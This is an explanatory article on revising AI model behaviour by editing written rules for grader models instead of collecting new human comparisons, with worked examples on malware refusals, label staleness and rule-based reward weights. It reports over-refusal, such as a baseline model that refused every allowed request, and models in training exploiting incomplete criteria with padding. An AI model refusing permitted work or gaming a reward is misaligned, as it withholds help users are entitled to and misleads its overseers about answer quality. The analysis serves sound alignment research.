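# Changing a Model's Behavior by Editing Written Rules Instead of Collecting New Human Comparisons

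## How a written policy reaches a model, and the case for editing it

Companies that release AI chat models write policies that set out what a model may do and how it should do it. A policy usually has two parts. The content policy sorts requests into allowed and disallowed categories, and the behavior policy specifies how the model should respond to each. The two terms come from *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), by Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI.

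Policies change often. In 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* says the draft drew partly on documentation OpenAI's staff already used. The company has revised it repeatedly since. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the usual causes: public feedback, ambiguities that staff notice in testing, changes in safety policy, and new products such as autonomous agents.

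Revising a written policy does not by itself change a model that has already finished training. Much of how a chat model handles delicate requests comes from earlier human judgments, in which people compared pairs of answers and training pushed the model toward the kind they preferred. After a revision, those judgments may no longer match the policy. The company can pay people to compare answers again, or it can write the policy as explicit rules that a second language model, the grader, reads and applies. With a grader, a revision starts with editing a text file. Advocates of this approach say it is cheaper and faster, but whether they are right depends on all the steps between editing a rule and changing the model's answers.

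### A refusal that has to change

Suppose a user asks a chat model for working malware. Under the current policy, the model must refuse briefly and add nothing. The company then revises the policy so that the model must still refuse but also offer a safe alternative, such as explaining how to protect a computer against malware. The reply "Sorry, I can't help with that," which used to be ideal, is now deficient. The revision changes only the behavior policy, because the content policy still disallows malware.

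The rules that Mu and colleagues published show how small this revision looks on paper. They broke their policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology". One of them, "Additional Content", is true when an answer goes beyond a brief refusal. For requests that call for what they term a hard refusal, their rules require "Additional Content" to be false. The revised policy requires it to be true. (Their policy was an example for experiments and did not reproduce the one OpenAI applies to its products.)

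*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a change of this kind, training GPT-5 to decline with a short reason and constructive alternatives where earlier models had simply refused. One test request asked for the current, battery and circuit resistance needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded version and refused a blunter one in a single line. GPT-5 withheld the figures even from the neutral version, pointed the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for vendors. This revision was larger than the one in the malware example because OpenAI also changed its content policy, replacing a test of whether the user sought advice on wrongdoing with a test of whether the answer would materially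 lower the barrier to harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering how models refuse, describes a growing body of research that also goes beyond bare refusals to offer explanations and safer alternatives.

### From human rankings to a trained model

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Without further training, it does little except continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the large, untuned model Llama 3.1 405B. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies the right name and then continues with text about state governors, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

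The classic remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI applied to GPT-3. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. GPT-3 learned to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six comparison pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Many such pairs make up preference data.

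The pairs then train a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number, a score, for any prompt and answer. The standard way to connect scores to labels is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

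The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the reward model scores the bare refusal to the malware request 2 and the refusal with an alternative 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives about a 73% chance that a rater prefers the bare refusal. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in its training data as probable as possible. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. If the rater did choose the bare refusal, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If a rater working from the revised policy had chosen the other answer, the same two scores would give a penalty of $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.31, and training would push the scores toward each other and eventually reverse their order. The score therefore reflects the policy the raters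 had in mind, but it is a single number, with no record of which policy that was or which sentence of it determined the rater's choice.

The labels are also noisy. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task.

Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model toward answers that score well. A penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting point, to keep it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Here the raters influence the model only through the scores, so if the reward model learned from old labels to score bare refusals highly, it will also do so on prompts that no rater saw.

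RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert also lists training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where the outcome can be verified, as in mathematics. RLHF and related methods are still mainly what developers use to train style and hard-to-quantify preferences, including how a model refuses a request.

### Four places where written rules enter

Written rules were part of this process from the start, because raters need instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed ones for each task and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. The label can depend on the instructions: when a request was potentially harmful, the team put helpfulness to the user first in the training data, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For refusals, Mu and colleagues give a simplified rule on a seven-point scale: a short apology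 with a statement of inability scores 7, each bad trait, such as judgmental language, takes off a point, and anything that contains disallowed content scores 1. The Model Spec also began partly as guidance of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Model Spec aims to guide AI behavior* described it as a guideline for researchers and "AI trainers" who produce data for RLHF.

Raters fall back on their own habits where the instructions leave a gap. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some raters favored answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. Editing the instructions has no effect on the model until people label new pairs using the new text, and the company then trains a reward model on those pairs and runs reinforcement learning again.

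The rules can instead go into the prompt of a grader that does the labelling. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this with roughly ten plain-language principles. Their model wrote two answers to a harmful prompt. A language model then received the prompt, both answers and a principle as a multiple-choice question, and its choice became the label. The team trained a reward model on these labels together with human labels for helpfulness. They also wanted to correct the evasiveness that raters had rewarded in their earlier work, which had produced an assistant that could keep evading questions for the rest of a conversation. After revising the rules, developers have the grader relabel the pairs, then train the reward model and the main model as before.

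Mu and colleagues objected that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the grader too much discretion, and that rules can be lost when preference data is used to convey them to a reward model. They moved the rules to a third place, the reward itself. In their method, the grader checks each answer against the propositions while the main model is training, and a weighted sum of its verdicts is added to the ordinary reward model's score. A rule-based reward is a training score that comes from a grader's verdicts on written criteria, each of which is one explicit rule for checking an answer.

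Other designs use written criteria at the same point. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues multiplied two scores between 0 and 1, one for how closely the answer follows the written safety specification and one for how helpful it is. A refusal that offers useful alternatives counts as helpful. In a hypothetical example, a bare refusal with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.2 gets 0.2 overall, while an equally safe refusal with a good alternative might get 0.7. Lambert describes another variant, which spread from late 2024, where a language model writes a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each training prompt.

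Finally, the operator can give the policy text to the model every time it runs. This makes it a policy-reading model, and an edit takes effect with the next request, without further training. In *PolicyAlign*, a paper from Alibaba and two research institutions, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that compliance becomes unstable as policies grow longer and more complex, and that such models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They instead train a model to behave without the policy text as it would with the text in its prompt.

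A company may use several of these places at once. In the first stage of GPT-5's safety training, OpenAI put the specification in the prompt, recorded the reasoning and answers a model produced with it, and then trained on those answers with the specification removed. Mu and colleagues used their rules alongside a helpfulness reward model trained on human comparisons. So one revision may require edits in more than one place, and some of what shapes the model may not be text that anyone can edit.

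### The argument for editing

The idea that written rules would make revisions easier dates from the first use of graders for labelling. Bai and colleagues gave four motivations for their method, and the last was to shorten each round of changes by "obviating the need to collect new human feedback labels when altering the objective".

In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that human data for safety is expensive and slow to collect, and "can become outdated as safety guidelines evolve". Fixing it often means relabelling it or collecting new data. They described their own method as "easy to update if the desired model behavior changes". In its announcement of the work, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI went further, saying that developers can modify or add rules quickly "without the need for extensive retraining".

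In 2026, Wu and colleagues argued that policies often appear before anyone can collect good training data for them. Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that became popular very quickly. Chinese agencies issued urgent security notices about it in March 2026, when training examples for the new requirements were still scarce. Wu and colleagues' objection is broader than OpenAI's, because it applies to any method that must first turn a policy into a carefully built dataset, whether people or machines build it. They also argue that training only on the new data risks making the model forget what it learned earlier, while full retraining costs too much.

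The argument that editing rules is better than collecting new comparisons needs five premises, which none of these papers lays out one by one.

1. Human labels embody the policy under which people gave them. A rater who preferred the bare refusal was right at the time, and the label goes on favoring bare refusals after the revision. If most labels would come out the same under both versions, there is much less to replace.

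2. A person can change a written rule in minutes. In Mu and colleagues' rules, the requirement on "Additional Content" goes from false to true. The minutes cover only the rewriting. Deciding what the policy should be comes first on either route, and Mu and colleagues assume that the people responsible have already done it.

3. The grader applies the new text as the company means it. "Additional content" could also describe a refusal followed by a sermon, or by half of the malware. The grader has to credit the safe alternative and nothing else that happens to make the answer longer.

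4. Other training signals do not cancel the new rule. Where a rule-based reward is added to an ordinary reward model's score, the two can disagree. If the old reward model still gives the bare refusal 2 and the fuller one 1, the rule must favor the fuller refusal by more than one point before training pushes the model toward it.

5. What follows the edit costs no more than what follows on the human route. Mu and colleagues have in mind a company that periodically fine-tunes its model to an updated specification, so a training run may well appear on both sides of the ledger. What remains is the work of adjusting and checking the grader, set against the work of instructing raters, auditing their labels and paying for new ones. Delay counts as well as money: OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind updates to the Model Spec, and usually writes the document for behavior zero to three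 months ahead. A policy-reading model needs no training run for a revision, but the company still has to find out whether the model follows the new text.

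## Which human comparisons a policy change makes stale

How many human comparisons a policy change makes stale depends on what the company changed and which answers people compared. The count must exclude comparisons whose labels are bad or useless for reasons unrelated to the policy, because editing a rule does not fix them.

### What counts as stale

A label is stale if it was right under the policy in force when a rater gave it, and is wrong or no longer decisive under the revised one. Let $L_P$ be the label that a careful rater would give a comparison pair when applying policy $P$. It can take three values: the first answer is better, the second is better, or undecided, meaning that neither answer is one the policy wants from the model. A recorded label $y$ is stale when

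$$y = L_{\text{old}} \quad \text{and} \quad y \neq L_{\text{new}}$$

If $y$ already differed from $L_{\text{old}}$, the rater mislabeled the comparison from the start. Such mistakes and disagreements are common. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other on 66.5% of comparisons about safety, and on only 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

Noise on that scale can hide a revision almost completely. Suppose two raters who use the same policy agree on a share $a$ of pairs, and a revision reverses the correct label on a share $s$. Agreement between an old label and a new one is then

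$$a(1-s) + (1-a)s$$

With $a$ at 66.5% and $s$ at 10%, agreement falls only to 63.2%. So if a company relabels a sample under its new policy and 37% of the labels change, it learns little about the policy's effect unless it also has people relabel a sample under the old policy to see how many labels change anyway.

The labels in Mu and colleagues' experiments that favored a US suicide hotline number are harder to classify. A new rule about local phone numbers would reveal the problem with them, but they were already wrong for users in other countries. They are therefore faulty rather than stale, though the company may still have to replace them.

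People's wishes can also change while the policy stays the same. The old labels then still match the policy, but the policy needs attention. Asking people who have not read the policy is one way to detect this. Yuan and colleagues had outside reviewers compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior without showing them OpenAI's policy. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the reviewers found the model trained on the new style of answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. They also preferred the new style when weighing safety and helpfulness together. This suggests that labels go stale most readily where instructions had overridden the raters' own preferences, as an instruction to reward bare refusals probably does. Labels based on the raters' own judgment might have remained largely valid after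 this revision.

Finally, a label can be right under both policies and still lose its value because the model has changed. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic collected some of its comparisons from models that it improved roughly every week, so that raters judged the kind of answer the latest model gave. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem distribution shift. After reinforcement learning, a model may write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, so the book recommends continuing to collect data. That expense recurs even if the policy never changes, so it should not be counted as a cost of revising the policy.

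Distinguishing a stale label from a mistaken one requires a record of which version of the policy the rater was using. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes how a platform tracks harmful posts, recommends numbering each version of a policy and periodically relabelling older items so that figures stay comparable.

### Four outcomes for an old set of comparisons

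After a policy is revised, some existing labels are still right, some now mark the worse answer as the better one, and some belong to pairs in which both answers are now wrong. The revised policy may also include distinctions that no existing pair covers.

The table applies this sorting to the malware example and to OpenAI's change of its policy on illicit behavior. Under the new policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the model no longer has to refuse a question about car thieves' most effective strategies, but it may give only a broad overview of commonly known methods. It must still refuse a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information. The pairs in the table are invented to illustrate OpenAI's rules.

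| After the revision | Malware example | OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Label still right | On how antivirus software works, a full answer beat a refusal | After a bomb threat, a refusal beat general information |
| Label reversed | A bare refusal beat a refusal with a safe alternative | On car thieves' strategies, a refusal beat a broad overview |
| Both answers now wrong | A bare refusal beat a refusal with a sermon | On car thieves' strategies, a refusal beat step-by-step instructions |
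| No pair covers the case | A safe alternative against one that gives away part of the malware | A broad overview against an overview with troubleshooting tips |

A comparison can be stale even if its label still ranks the two answers correctly. This is easy to miss when the new policy rules out both answers. For example, a bare refusal is still better than a lecture, but the label favors an answer the company no longer wants, and the pair doesn't show the reward model what a good answer looks like.

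### A thousand pairs under the malware revision

In an invented example, a company holds 1,000 comparison pairs about safety, all labelled correctly under the old policy. The policy revision does not cover the prompts in 600 of these pairs. The prompts in the other 400 ask for malware or similar help. The old policy called for a bare refusal to such requests, so labellers chose one every time.

| Pairs | Old winner | Old loser | After the revision |
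|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Various | Various | Still right |
| 100 | Bare refusal | Refusal with a safe alternative | Reversed |
| 200 | Bare refusal | Working malware | Both wrong |
| 100 | Bare refusal | Refusal with a sermon | Both wrong |

By the definition above, 400 labels are stale, or 40%. Only 100 of them, 10% of the set, push training in the wrong direction. The stale share varies widely by type of request. Every label on the malware requests is stale. A quarter of these labels are reversed, and the other three quarters belong to pairs in which both answers are wrong.

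The company could delete the 100 reversed pairs, but the reward model would then learn from 300 malware comparisons in which the bare refusal always wins. The refusal with an alternative, which the company now wants, would not appear at all, so nothing in the data would rank it above the bare refusal.

Reversing those 100 labels works much better. The data then rank the safe alternative above the bare refusal, and the bare refusal above both the malware and the sermon. Because the Bradley-Terry formula fits one score to each answer, these comparisons combine into a single ranking with the safe alternative on top. The 300 pairs with two wrong answers become useful again because they keep the malware and the sermons at the bottom of that ranking. A person or a grader must first check that each of the 100 fuller refusals offered something safe.

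Neither step adds a comparison between a safe alternative and one that gives away half of the malware. The 1,000 pairs include no such comparison because both kinds of response lost to a bare refusal under the old policy, so raters had no reason to tell them apart. A reward model trained on the corrected set could learn that longer refusals are better and reward dangerous ones along with safe ones.

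### How many labels change in practice

No AI company appears to have published how many labels one of its own policy revisions overturned. The closest substitute is a dataset that people labelled under two standards. In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) built one called ASSEBench from records of AI agents doing tasks such as managing email or controlling household devices. Experts marked 1,476 records in its safety portion as safe or unsafe and flagged those where the verdict was debatable. They then judged the flagged records again, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one.

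The strict standard counts 835 records as unsafe and the lenient one counts 575, so at least 260 labels (17.6%) differ. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) puts the ambiguous items at only about 10% of ASSEBench. The two figures are compatible if the 10% refers to the whole dataset of 2,293 records, since 260 is 11% of that total. But 817 of those records concern security and have only one label each, so they cannot show any effect of a changed standard.

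The number of labels that go stale depends on whether the policy becomes stricter or more lenient. The experts originally labeled 806 records as unsafe. Switching to the strict standard added 29, about 2% of the set, while switching to the lenient standard removed 231, nearly 16%. The effect also varied by subject. Of 113 records about controlling devices, 89 were unsafe by the strict standard and 37 by the lenient one. Of 71 records about financial operations, 47 were unsafe by the strict standard and 46 by the lenient one. An average over the whole set would greatly understate the effect for a company whose product controls devices.

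Two features of ASSEBench distort the total in opposite directions. The experts re-judged only flagged records, so the total leaves out any other labels that a new standard would have changed. But Luo and colleagues deliberately kept debatable records when they trimmed the dataset, which makes disagreement more frequent than in ordinary data.

These verdicts also apply to single records, whereas a comparison pair contains two answers. If the verdict changes for 17.6% of answers, the share of pairs with at least one changed answer lies between 17.6%, if both answers in a pair always change together, and 35.2%, if they never do. Some of those pairs would keep their label, but loosening a standard is especially likely to reverse it. If a refusal was preferred to an unsafe answer that now counts as safe, the more helpful of the two should now be preferred, and that will often be the answer previously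 rejected.

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided part of the problem by having annotators assign 4,000 prompts and answers to five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme. A strict regime permits only the benign tier, and a loose one permits the lowest three. Moving from strict to loose changes the verdict on exactly 25% of items, but only because half the set is benign and the other four tiers have equal shares. The tiers remain correct when the threshold moves, so a program can work out the new verdicts. *Safe RLHF* offers a similar benefit by having raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, so a company can change how it weighs the two without discarding either set of labels. Neither format helps if the revision redefines "severe" or "helpful".

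Pairs with two wrong answers may be far more common than these figures suggest. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check every answer in two public sets of human comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, against one written safety policy. The model judged 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe. Keeping only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one left about 16% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 8% of HH-RLHF.

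The raters for PKU-SafeRLHF were asked to pick the safer of two answers, and they did so correctly even when both were harmful, so Kumar and colleagues overstate the fault when they describe the labels as effectively inverted. In HH-RLHF, a rejected answer was often just less helpful. The labels failed because the new policy required a different judgment. The paper's figures depend on one small grader and a strict filter, and no company had revised a policy between the labeling and the reuse, so the figures do not estimate the effect of a typical revision. They do show that a set of more than 40,000 careful comparisons can contain few pairs that suit a new purpose.

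Many rule edits probably make almost no comparisons stale. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) divided the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky into 177 rules, gave them to language models, and asked which rules supported each verdict. Across 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful or sensitive, two of the models between them never cited 40% of the rules. A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced its verdict, but if a rule decides no case in a dataset, rewording it is unlikely to make any label there stale.

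### What OpenAI's recent revisions would do to old labels

OpenAI revised its Model Spec at least four times between September 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. These revisions would affect existing human comparisons in very different ways.

The update of September 12, 2025 changed the style of refusals to safe completion. Like the malware revision, but on a larger scale, this would produce both reversed labels and pairs with two wrong answers. The update also renamed the highest level of authority from Platform to Root and placed it above the system level, which had previously been its equal. That could matter only for pairs in which instructions from the two levels conflict. GPT-5 was already giving safe completions in August, when Yuan and colleagues published their paper, so the date on a public document is a poor guide to when labels went stale inside the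 company.

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added a section that discourages the model from fostering isolation or emotional reliance. Much of this is new, so older comparisons would not cover it. In some older comparisons, the preferred reply could change, for example where raters had favored a warm reply that encouraged a lonely user to depend on the model.

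The December 18, 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The same two answers may now need different labels for adults and teenagers, because a romantic role-play that is acceptable for an adult may be unacceptable for a teenager. If a pair has no record of the user's age, its label may be right for one group and wrong for the other, and nobody can correct it without adding the age.

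The August 18, 2026 update clarified how the model should handle false premises and removed guidance written for models that did not reason before answering. Revisions can also loosen a policy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced an earlier update that stressed the freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. Under such a policy, labels that favored refusing a controversial but harmless question would reverse.

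If raters work from a draft policy, their labels may be out of date before training starts. Lilian Weng, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, told VentureBeat that staff spend a long time discussing the nuances of a policy and that "by the end, the policy may have already evolved". Waiting for the final text avoids wasting labels but delays data collection. With written rules, the company doesn't have to pay for labels under each draft.

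### Repairing human data without collecting it again

A set of comparisons can also fail even when every label in it is right. Mu and colleagues ran into this while building a human-data baseline for their rule-based rewards. After its first round of reinforcement learning, the baseline model scored perfectly on safety but refused every allowed request in their evaluation.

They traced the fault to missing comparisons. Raters had been told to collect varied responses to requests the model should answer, but not how many of those responses should be refusals. Only a third of the data for allowed requests included a refusal as a bad example. Across the set, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. So the reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers, even though the safety data made up just 1% of its training data.

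The repair required no new judgments from raters. Mu and colleagues wrote about 50 refusals. For each allowed request, they replaced one of the inferior answers with one of these refusals. The model they trained on the altered data no longer refused everything, but in a human evaluation it still refused about 15% of allowed requests, compared with about 2% for a model trained on helpfulness data alone.

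The patch suggests that a company can sometimes correct wrong human data without going back to its raters. It took little work because the policy already determined every new label. Refusing an allowed request is always a mistake, so one list of refusals could work for all allowed requests.

The same trick would work for part of the malware revision. Once the company has a good refusal for a prompt, it can take a bare refusal from a list and add it as the losing answer. Good refusals are harder to mass-produce because the safe alternative has to fit the request. Advice on protecting a computer wouldn't help someone who asked about fireworks. For each of the 300 pairs with two wrong answers, a person or a model would still have to write a suitable winner, and someone would have to check that it was safe.

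## What has to be redone when a rule in a rule-based reward is edited

A label on a comparison pair becomes outdated when the policy changes because it combines what the answers contain with which answer the policy favors. The rule-based reward that Mu and colleagues built at OpenAI separates the two. A grader records what an answer contains, and a set of rules turns that record into a ranking. After a rule is edited, the company can keep some parts of this system and must rebuild others, depending on how much of it the edit affects.

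### From yes-or-no statements to a score

The smallest part is the proposition. For each of the 21 propositions, the grader has a prompt with a description of the relevant policy, a few worked examples and an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". The method uses the probabilities of those two words rather than the grader's one-word answer, so a response might get 0.95 for "contains a short apology" and 0.02 for judgmental language. Mu and colleagues split the policy into propositions because they found that language models are more accurate at judging one narrow question than at rating a response against a whole policy.

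Rules then determine which combinations are good. Each of three response types has its own set of rules: hard refusals for requests such as malware, soft refusals for users who want to harm themselves, and compliance for requests the policy allows. In a simplified example, an ideal hard refusal states that the model can't comply and isn't judgmental. A judgmental refusal is less good, and complying is unacceptable. The experiments used five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. An ideal hard refusal needs a short apology, a statement of inability and no additional content. An insult makes it unacceptable, but a reference to safety policy is only undesired.

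The numbers that go into the reward are called features. Most are the proposition probabilities. The other five are class probabilities, which a program obtains by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define each class and then rescaling the results to add up to one. Hard refusals have 20 features, soft refusals 23 and compliance 18. For a prompt $p$ and an answer $c$, the total reward is

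$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from the ordinary reward model, which in the main experiment was trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Each $\phi_i$ is a feature with weight $w_i$.

People label answers in only one step. The researchers marked the propositions true or false for 518 synthetic answers, called the gold set, and adjusted the grader's prompts by hand until its labels agreed well with theirs. The set contains 268 answers to allowed requests, 132 to requests that call for a hard refusal, and 118 to requests that call for a soft refusal.

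### How the weights get their values

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues needed answers whose ranking they already knew. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they had a model trained only for helpfulness write four answers with specified traits. For a malware request, these would be a perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and the malware itself. The grader and other automatic filters checked each answer for the intended traits, and the model tried again if the answer failed. This produced about 27,000 answers without any human labels. The perfect answers also served as examples for the main model to imitate before reinforcement learning.

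The weights minimize a hinge loss over all pairs in which the rules rank answer $a$ above answer $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,a,b)\in D} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\bigr)$$

The penalty on a pair is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point, so larger weights gain nothing beyond that. According to OpenAI's announcement, the weights are restrained in this way because the rules should enforce the safety policy without outweighing what the ordinary reward model has learned about things like writing style.

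Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per category were enough.

The malware example shows what the fit does. Suppose again that the reward model gives the bare refusal 2 and the refusal with a safe alternative 1, and that the two answers differ in only one feature, the probability of "Additional Content", which is 0.05 for the bare refusal and 0.95 for the fuller one. Under the old rule the bare refusal should win. It already leads by one point, so a weight of zero will do. Under the new rule the fuller refusal should win, and the penalty becomes

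$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + (2 + 0.05w) - (1 + 0.95w)\bigr) = \max(0,\; 2 - 0.9w)$$

This reaches zero when $w$ is about 2.2. If the company edited the rule but kept the old weight of zero, the bare refusal would still score one point higher.

The company can check the new reward before it trains anything. Mu and colleagues set aside some of the ranked answers and counted how often the total reward put a worse answer above the ideal one. With their best grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliance. The check is partly circular, because the same grader helped filter the answers. If the grader applies a proposition incorrectly, the error can affect both the fit and the test, and only the gold set is likely to expose it.

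### Four edits compared

All four edits in the table require new weights and a new training run for the main model. They differ in the preparation.

| Edit | Gold set | Grader prompts | Synthetic answers | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a proposition's rank | Keep | Keep | Write new ideal answers | Keep |
| Reword a proposition | Recheck its labels | Retune one | Re-score, replace some | Keep |
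| Add a proposition | Label it | Write one | Re-score, add answers that vary the trait | Keep |
| Add a content category | Add answers on the new topic | Revise those that describe the content policy | Write a set for every new prompt | Collect new ones and a way to detect them |

### Changing the rank of a proposition

When the malware revision reverses the requirement on "Additional Content", the gold labels and the grader's prompt can stay the same, because both concern only what an answer contains, which the revision doesn't change. This is the method's clearest advantage over comparison pairs. In the invented set of 1,000 pairs, the same revision made every label on the malware requests outdated.

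The synthetic answers need more work. A program can rank them again from their propositions, but all the formerly ideal hard refusals are bare. Some of the faulty refusals probably contain extra content, but nobody designed that content to help the user. A model therefore has to write new ideal answers, and the company has to decide how far below them to rank a bare refusal. In Mu and colleagues' data, 2,959 prompts called for a hard refusal. A few hundred new answers would be enough to refit the weights. But the old ideal answers also serve as examples to imitate. If they stay in that set, the model being trained first learns to give bare refusals and then loses reward for giving them.

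Both uses of the ideal answers matter. In tests on a smaller model, 77% of hard refusals had the ideal style after training with both the examples and the rule-based reward, compared with 62% with only the rule-based reward and 0% with only the examples.

The weights need refitting after the edit. The program now counts additional content toward the ideal class, which immediately changes the class probabilities used in the reward. But the weight on "Additional Content" still reflects the old ranking and can cancel some of the effect.

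The rules apply to a response type rather than a topic, so by changing this one value the company also unintentionally changes how the model refuses to write hate speech or illegal sexual content.

### Rewording a proposition

Once the rules reward "Additional Content", a refusal followed by a paragraph on the history of computer viruses can count as ideal. Other propositions catch the worst additions, such as a sermon (judgmental) or half of the requested malware (disallowed content), but not harmless padding. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the general problem that models in training may exploit incomplete criteria, so a higher score need not mean a better answer.

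The company might therefore narrow the definition to "offers a safe alternative relevant to the request". Some gold labels would then be wrong, because the refusal with the history paragraph was labeled true and should now be labeled false. Only hard refusals use this proposition, so the researchers would have at most 132 answers to recheck, with one yes-or-no question each. Rewording the proposition about judgmental language could require rechecking up to all 518 answers in the gold set, because all three response types use it. The researchers may also need to label more answers, since a gold set designed for the old policy may contain few good alternatives.

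The next step is prompt tuning. In the cycle that Mu and colleagues describe, the grader classifies the gold answers, and researchers study its mistakes and rewrite the prompt, often repeating this a few times. Accuracy measured with the old wording is weak evidence of accuracy with the new wording. Once the prompt works, the grader re-scores this proposition on nearly 12,000 synthetic answers to hard-refusal prompts, and the company replaces the ideal answers that don't fit the new definition.

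So changing a few words can take more human effort than reversing a rule's requirement, even though both look like small edits in the text file. Still, the researchers answer a narrow factual question about each response rather than decide which of two responses is better overall.

### Adding a proposition

Alternatively, the company could leave "Additional Content" alone and add a proposition called "Safe Alternative". The existing labels would stay valid, and the rules could distinguish useful additions from padding. The company would have to write a grader prompt for the new proposition, collect gold labels for it, and add it to the rules for each response type where it matters.

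It can also be outside the ranking. Several of Mu and colleagues' propositions belong to no class for a particular response type but are still features, so the fit can give them whatever weight improves the order. "Partially Complies" is one of these for hard refusals. It is defined as answering "some part or aspect of the request", and a grader might decide that a safe alternative does that. Its old weight is probably negative, since partial compliance in the old data usually meant leaking something harmful. So before adding a proposition, the company should check whether existing ones penalize the same behavior.

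The synthetic answers must also vary in the new trait independently of other traits. If every ideal answer offers a safe alternative and every bad answer is judgmental and offers none, the fit cannot separate the effect of the missing alternative from the effect of the judgmental tone. The set therefore needs polite refusals with no alternative and others with an irrelevant one.

Adding a proposition raises the number of features for hard refusals only from 20 to 21. During reinforcement learning, it also requires one more grader request for each answer the model writes to a prompt that calls for a hard refusal. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point to this growth in grader requests as a limitation of long lists of criteria.

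### Adding a content category

Suppose the company wants safe alternatives for malware requests only. Mu and colleagues' content policy puts malware under criminal advice, along with questions about how to kill someone, so the company has to split the category and give malware its own response type, with its own rules and weights. A subject the policy doesn't cover, such as private information about individuals, raises the same problems and needs more new material.

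The model learns from the prompts it sees in training, so the company needs requests in the new category and harmless requests that resemble them. Without the harmless ones, the model can learn to refuse anything on the topic. Mu and colleagues therefore included allowed requests close to each disallowed category, such as requests to classify or summarize harmful text. *C-Instrument* (2026), a paper about training a model to label requests as safe or unsafe, uses matched pairs for the same purpose. In one pair, a user asks what a phishing email looks like, and another asks for help writing a convincing one. In a second pair, one user asks for the address of the Norwegian parliament and another asks for a coworker's home address.

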